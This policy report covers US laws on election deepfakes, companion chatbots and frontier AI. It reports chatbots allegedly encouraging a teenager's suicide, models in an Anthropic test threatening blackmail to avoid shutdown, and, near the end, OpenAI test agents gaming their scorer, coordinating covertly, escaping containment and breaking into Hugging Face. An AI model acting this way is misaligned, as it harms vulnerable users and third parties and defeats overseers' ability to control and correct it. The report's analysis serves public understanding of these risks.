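California's election law was partly a reaction to a parody advertisement that Elon Musk shared in July 2024. It imitated the voice of Kamala Harris, then running for president. Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such videos illegal and signed a bill that September. The parody's creator sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law 15 days after Newsom signed it. In August 2025 the judge struck it down for violating freedom of speech. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to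 remove deceptive election content, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. In January 2026 a federal court blocked Hawaii's election law, also because it could suppress parody and satire.

Minnesota's law on election deepfakes survived an early challenge in 2025, but the appeals court ruled only on who could sue and how long they had waited. It did not decide whether the law violates free speech. The state has since banned "nudification" tools, which make clothed people look naked, and Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026), a technology writer with no sympathy for Musk or such tools, thinks the ban is so broad that xAI should win. Laws against sexual deepfakes can therefore also be vulnerable in court. The criminal laws that state courts have upheld punish people who knowingly publish an image of a real person, and most make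 an exception for matters of public concern. A law on election deepfakes can't easily make that exception, because elections are a matter of public concern.

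## Teenage suicides and the laws on companion chatbots

A sexual deepfake is harmful in itself, and investigators can often trace it to the person who made it. A chatbot's contribution to a suicide is much harder to establish. California passed its first law on companion chatbots in 2025, before any court had decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

That law defines a *companion chatbot* as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to the lawyers Eichen and Leong in *Adam's Law* (2026), the definition covers apps that offer invented characters to talk to, and probably some general-purpose chatbots.

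### What the parents allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app. According to Claims Journal (2025), she alleges that the app's chatbots presented themselves to him as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. She also alleges that he was exchanging messages with one of its characters moments before he died. Extracts from his chats show the same character telling him on another occasion not to hurt himself.

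The companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. She did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury is unlikely to hear the case.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a note. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Tech Digest, it told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over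 ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reported that when the Raines sued, a spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), who wrote one of the later bills, notes in a statement that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. ChatGPT could have urged him to seek help many times and still have given dangerous replies, and the count doesn't separate the two.

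### From the lawsuits to Congress

Neither death was a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because most people learned of the deaths months later, when the parents sued. Garcia and Matthew Raine then testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Garcia said her son had spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", K-12 Dive reported. Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children. Such orders gather information but do not require companies to change their products.

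In October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime to knowingly provide a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, while bereaved parents watched. Roll Call reported that an amendment limited the required age checks to companion chatbots, leaving out more general models.

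The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. In August another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the proposals conflict with a package the House has already passed, which several senators consider too weak.

### California's choice between two bills

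California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom two chatbot bills in September 2025. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 was well advanced before the Raines sued, and Garcia had testified for it at several hearings. An early version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, would have required regular audits and limited the unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but the final version included neither provision.

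AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, or validating a child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety.

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. AB 1064 would have judged them by what their chatbots could do, which is a hard standard to meet because a chatbot's answers vary. If a chatbot had ten million conversations a week with minors and encouraged self-harm in one of every million, it would do so about ten times a week, and its maker could foresee that. Read literally, AB 1064 would have required the company to exclude minors.

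Industry groups made a similar argument, recorded in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). They also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old's question about Santa Claus if it had to put accuracy ahead of the child's beliefs. Supporters, led by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, replied that the bill covered only the worst behaviour. They said the harms came from companies' decisions to simulate intimacy and keep children talking.

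On 13 October, two weeks after signing the state's law on frontier AI, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and promised to work on a new bill. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Newsom's objection was sound, though the lobbying may well have influenced his decision.

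Legislators had passed both bills easily. SB 243 passed its final votes by 59 to 1 and 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, and AB 1064 passed by 60 to 8 and 31 to 6. The governor's veto stopped AB 1064, the stricter bill.

### Adam's Law

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Legislators then based SB 1119 on the measure and named the bill Adam's Law. Adam's mother, Maria Raine, campaigned and testified for it. Because the evidence for the identifiable-victim effect is weak, her work probably helped the bill more than her son's name did.

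The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, about 17 months after Adam's death. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Companies that let children use companion chatbots will have to assess the risks before release and submit to independent audits. By default, a child's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit the child's time on it. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line such as 988.

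Adam's Law also covers many of the harmful replies listed in AB 1064, but companies are liable only if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent them, according to Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. A company can therefore comply even if its chatbot sometimes gives a harmful reply. This largely answers Newsom's objection to the earlier bill, though courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable.

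| Measure | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Crisis protocol and reminders that the chatbot is not human | In force since November 2025 |
| SB 243 (California) | Crisis protocol and AI disclosure; break reminders every three hours for known minors | In force since January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 |
| AB 1064 (California) | No companion chatbots for minors unless "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms | Vetoed |
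| Colorado's 2026 law | Age estimation for public conversational AI services | Passed; draft regulations issued in August |
| Adam's Law (California) | Age checks or child protections for everyone; audits, safer defaults and crisis response | Takes effect in January 2027, with most duties from July |
| GUARD Act (federal) | No AI companions for minors; age checks | Approved by committee only |

California has also temporarily banned toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

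### Eight states sue OpenAI

Attorneys general can act without a new chatbot law. On 14 October 2026, those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and families have filed dozens of private suits.

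The eight states allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions, and that OpenAI misled the public about the chatbot's safety. To win on the last claim, a state would need to show that OpenAI deceived consumers, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and wanted rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that the states' allegations may all predate that version. But in October Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

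### Conversations are not harms

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI gave no separate figure for teenagers and cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect.

Small errors matter at that scale. Suppose that 0.1% of users really show such signs, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and two in five of those flags would be wrong.

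Even a perfect count could not show what ChatGPT caused, because many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot. In a 2023 federal survey, one in five American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. That rough base rate implies about 1,400 suicides a week in any group of 800 million people. ChatGPT's users differ from the world population, but there are so many of them that some will die by suicide soon after using it even if it has no effect.

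Suppose that a million people discuss suicidal plans with a chatbot, and that 1,000 of them would die within a year without it. If its replies lead 200 of those 1,000 to get help that saves them, but contribute to the deaths of 100 people who would otherwise have lived, 900 die. The families of those 100 would be right to blame the chatbot, yet banning it would raise the number of deaths by 100. If it instead saved 100 people and contributed to 200 deaths, a ban would save 100 lives. We therefore can't tell whether a ban would save lives just from the number of people who discuss suicide with a chatbot.

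Researchers can't yet say which case is closer to the truth. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on existing users' own accounts and had no comparison group. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, with 210 adults. Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, but staff monitored the conversations, and nobody does that for a teenager using an ordinary app.

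Other evidence is less encouraging. In a four-week experiment with 981 adults, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. The chatbots handled the least and most dangerous questions fairly well but were inconsistent on those in between.

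None of these studies measured deaths, and newer models may behave differently. The allegations are serious enough to justify making chatbots safer, but they don't show that chatbots increase suicides overall.

From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures will need to be interpreted carefully, because a company that gets better at recognising distress will report more referrals.

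### Do the remedies fit?

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are poorly suited to these two cases. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Sewell knew the character was not a real person, and the app already displayed a notice that its characters' remarks were made up. Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and probably never mistook it for a person. A break reminder every three hours also has no effect on conversations shorter than that.

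Crisis protocols address the alleged harm more directly, but a referral alone is not enough. If OpenAI's account is right, Adam received more than 100 prompts to seek help. The rest of the conversation also matters, especially after hours of messages, when OpenAI admits its safeguards can weaken. After SB 243 became law, Garcia said a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law does not ban all discussion of suicide, and a chatbot that refused to discuss it might leave a frightened child without a response. Alerting a parent could bring help quickly, but it could also discourage a teenager from being honest or make things worse in an abusive home.

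Age checks let companies apply special rules to children, but they protect nobody by themselves. When an app store can't supply a user's age, California's proposed rules would let companies estimate it from a face scan or check an identity document. Adults would also have to give up some privacy, and protections reserved for children wouldn't help adults in crisis.

A ban on companion chatbots for minors could have kept Sewell off Character.AI. The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 without a law requiring it. A ban might not have affected Adam, who used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Extending the ban to general-purpose chatbots would deprive teenagers of tutoring and translation, and some of them of support. Until researchers know more about how chatbots affect suicide, rules that try to remove dangerous replies while keeping useful ones are easier to defend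 than a general ban.

Industry and civil-liberties groups also object to how legislators and courts are handling the problem. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a technology think tank paper, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns of a moral panic. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans and age verification. Privacy and civil-liberties groups consider the GUARD Act's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades, and that the judge in Garcia's case gave the issue only cursory attention.

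The families reply that they are suing over the design of a product, not the expression of an idea. Unlike a book, a chatbot can adapt its words to one child's despair for months. They also reject OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT, because a company that offers teenagers a sympathetic listener can expect some of them to be suicidal. That is a strong argument for a duty to design chatbots with such users in mind, but the Raines must still prove that a safer design would have prevented their son's death.

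## Frontier AI laws passed on warnings and demonstrations

No disaster preceded the first American laws on catastrophic risks from AI. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws about AI systems that might contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If lawmaking depends on vivid events, either something else took the place of a disaster or these laws were unusually easy to pass.

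The laws cover *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They address *misuse*, in which people use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. They also address *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and they cannot easily stop it.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used over 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly ten times as many as any model of the time. It therefore concerned models "not yet known to exist", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then one of the best models, could cause the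 kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent.

That harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed a serious crime on its own. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, test the model for dangerous abilities and be able to shut it down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

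Wiener's supporters relied mainly on warnings from experts. The committee's staff quoted a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of possible human extinction. Wiener also appealed to experience with earlier technologies. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen".

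The state senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) said that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. A judge soon blocked one of those, the election deepfake law, so addressing a known risk did not guarantee a sound law.

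Senator Wiener's office replied that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises.

### The report and SB 53

Newsom asked three academics to lead a group to advise him on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should consider predictions, simulations, experience with other technologies and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as harms that had already happened. They acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. They recommended that companies disclose more about their models, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.

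The final version of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out in June 2025, three months after a draft. According to a summary, *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, evidence had grown in those months that AI models could help novices with weapons and that developers might lose control of the models.

Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The sponsors could now cite a panel the governor had chosen rather than rely on open letters. They quoted the panel's statement that evidence of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "unclear but growing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

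The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
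- evaded the control of its developer or user

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law sets no safety standard for models. A company has to explain how it decides whether a model is safe enough, but the state can't reject the explanation.

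SB 53 therefore dropped the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the board that would have overseen developers. Legislators weakened the bill further in the Assembly with late changes that removed independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and ended protection for contractors who report dangers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). That fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have to publish a plan.

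| | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
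| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored small models, but SB 53, which he signed, also applies only to very large ones. SB 53's lighter duties better explain his change of mind.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes cited an international scientific report on AI safety and real cases of misuse, including online scams. He also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

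The original act resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual audits and allowed fines of up to $30 million. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, opponents argued that the act would put unworkable burdens on developers and obstruct innovation.

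City & State (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's law. She signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in March 2026. The amendments removed the deployment ban, the audits and the special protection for employees who report dangers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and created an office to enforce the law.

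Illinois used the same definition but restored the audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. But the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

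The evidence in Illinois was more concrete than in California two years earlier. Wisor testified that three leading companies had found in their own tests that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility.

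Those two examples fit the law poorly. A shooting planned with a chatbot's encouragement does not involve any of the weapons the law lists, and the chatbot has neither acted unsupervised nor escaped anyone's control. The attack on the utility would count only if the model had worked without meaningful human oversight and could have done far more damage. The proposal already existed, and its advocates attached the latest events to it, as Kingdon would expect.

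### Substitutes for a disaster

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely an unprecedented event is by whether they can construct a plausible story that leads to it. Experts, campaigners and companies have supplied legislators with such stories. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement did not describe how extinction might happen, so its force came from its signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

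CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers, used more personal demonstrations. In May 2025 it showed legislative staff in Sacramento fake news stories, phishing emails and deepfakes built from information anyone could find online. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal let CivAI copy his face and voice, and called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. An Arizona election official who used the same material explained its appeal: "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." Although a newer demonstration covered biological attacks, most concerned fraud and disinformation, so they were more relevant to deepfake laws than to SB 53.

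Also in 2025, Anthropic tested how AI models would behave if they faced replacement. Its researchers gave models access to an invented company's email, which showed that an executive who planned to shut the models down was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and said they knew of no such case in real use.

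In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. Withholding a product costs a company money, which makes such a warning more credible than a signature on a letter, but the warning is also good publicity for the company's technology. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. By the time Pritzker signed SB 315, Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards.

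AI companies issued more warnings about national security in September 2026. Members of Congress quickly expressed concern, but neither party had agreed on a plan, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves.

### Did any of them change a decision?

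No public record shows that a warning or demonstration changed a particular legislator's vote. The extinction statement appears in the committee's analysis of SB 1047, so legislators had a chance to read it. But the state senate had already voted 32 to 1 for the bill, and nobody knows how its members would have voted without the statement. The committee on which Lowenthal sat later approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, but the vote doesn't show whether the demonstration persuaded members or they would have supported the bill anyway.

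Mythos came up during the debate in Illinois, where the House passed SB 315 unanimously and the Senate passed it 52 to 5. But the bill followed two existing state laws, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI wanted states to adopt matching rules while there was no federal law. With so little opposition, the bill might well have passed without Mythos.

The governors' decisions are more revealing, because both refused strict rules and accepted lighter ones. In California, the evidence had grown and the duties had shrunk by the time Newsom signed SB 53, so either change could explain his decision. New York helps separate the two explanations, because its legislators sent Hochul a strict act in 2025, when much of the newer evidence was available, and she still insisted on a law close to California's. Better evidence may have helped justify having a law, but it was not enough to win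 a governor's approval for a ban on risky releases.

These laws also required little of the companies. SB 53's sponsors argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. California's justice department expected its work under the bill to cost about $2 million a year. If the law lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion incident by 0.2 percentage points, the expected savings would cover the department's cost, though not the companies' compliance costs.

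After the Chatsworth train crash, Congress required a $13 billion safety system despite doubts at the agency in charge. No AI warning has led to anything comparable. But legislators in California and New York voted for strict AI bills without a disaster, which counts against any theory that treats one as essential. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have partly substituted for a disaster, because it was sudden, almost everyone heard about it, and it made powerful AI much easier to imagine.

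There is also little sign of general panic. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about AI that generates text and images, while 38% were optimistic or excited. Specialists and advocacy groups were the main campaigners for these laws, which is closer to Kingdon's account than to the story of Love Canal.

### How much proof to demand

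Critics of SB 1047 thought its supporters relied on speculation instead of evidence. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, and several colleagues told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. The venture capitalist Martin Casado argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should write new rules only once they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

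Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a deadly germ, and one in 10,000 would succeed using textbooks and search engines. If help from an AI model raises that to three in 10,000, the marginal risk is two in 10,000, or one extra success every five years on average. A regulator who ignored the original one in 10,000 would blame AI for attacks that would have happened anyway. SB 53 partly adopts this reasoning by excluding risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere.

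Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who studied political deepfakes, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding proof before regulation can prevent anyone from collecting that proof, because companies know the most about their own models and can choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

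They add that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still have been 39%. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the annual risk is low.

The history of tobacco shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular warning is true. Alar's manufacturer also had a financial reason to ask for more research, yet the campaigners' estimate of the risk was far above the government's. Companies' interests are a poor guide to who is right about AI, because companies are on both sides. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

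The two camps disagree less about SB 53 than about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to begin with rules that produce information. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and his co-authors demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Both camps can accept a duty to publish safety plans, but a power to keep a model off the market is much harder to justify without some idea of how likely the harm is.

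Laboratory demonstrations can't supply that likelihood, because they show that something can happen, not how often it does. The frequency of blackmail in ordinary use, for example, is roughly the product of two numbers:

how often the tempting situation arises × how often the model gives in to it

Suppose a model resorts to blackmail 80% of the time when it faces the situation in the demonstration, and it handles a billion tasks a day. There would be 800 cases of blackmail a day if the situation arose once in a million tasks, but fewer than one on average if it arose once in a billion. The demonstration would look the same in both cases, because the researchers created the situation themselves. It does show that such behaviour is possible, and it gives developers something specific to fix.

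The objection is weaker for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon or cyberattack can create the necessary situation on purpose. A test of what the model can do is therefore more informative, but it still doesn't show how many people would try or how many would succeed.

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By early November he had softened and told reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Executives who warn about their own products may have mixed motives, but the warnings would be a hoax only if the people giving them didn't believe them. The hoax claim is hard to reconcile with the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who don't run the companies whose models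 the laws cover.

From January 2027, California's emergency services office must send legislators an annual, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has led to harm. A developer must report being deceived by its own model only if the deception substantially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's blackmail experiment would not have qualified, so a short list of incidents would not be strong evidence that the models are safe.

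## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the response in Congress

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence that developers might lose control of their AI models came from staged experiments. In July, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role, House members introduced two bills on frontier AI. Congress had not enacted either bill more than four months later.

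### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It runs such tests in an isolated environment and switches off some safeguards to see the most a model can do. Each *agent*, a copy of a model that carries out a task by itself using software tools, was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents’ behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

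Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and some joined in even though they recognised that this was outside their task. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but thought the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

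OpenAI gave the main dates in a technical report in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unexpected activity by agents, but they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, takes it offline, adds protections and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
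| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The agents gained administrator access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets on its platform, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). No one reported any injuries, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

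Much of this account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and said these tools were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so no one has independently confirmed the company's explanation of why staff let the test continue in June.

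The incident was a limited loss of control. OpenAI did not intend the attack, and when it blocked one route in early July, agents found another within days. But staff stopped the tests once they understood what was happening. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a *warning shot*, meaning an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not catastrophic.

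The incident also came closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than Love Canal or the teenage suicides did. The attack was sudden and unusual, it showed that greater harm was possible, and most legislators learned of OpenAI's role at the same time as the public.

### Bills older than the news

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". It also cited the Commerce Department's earlier use of an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities.

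The printed text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very powerful AI systems. They would have to be able to shut their systems down, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

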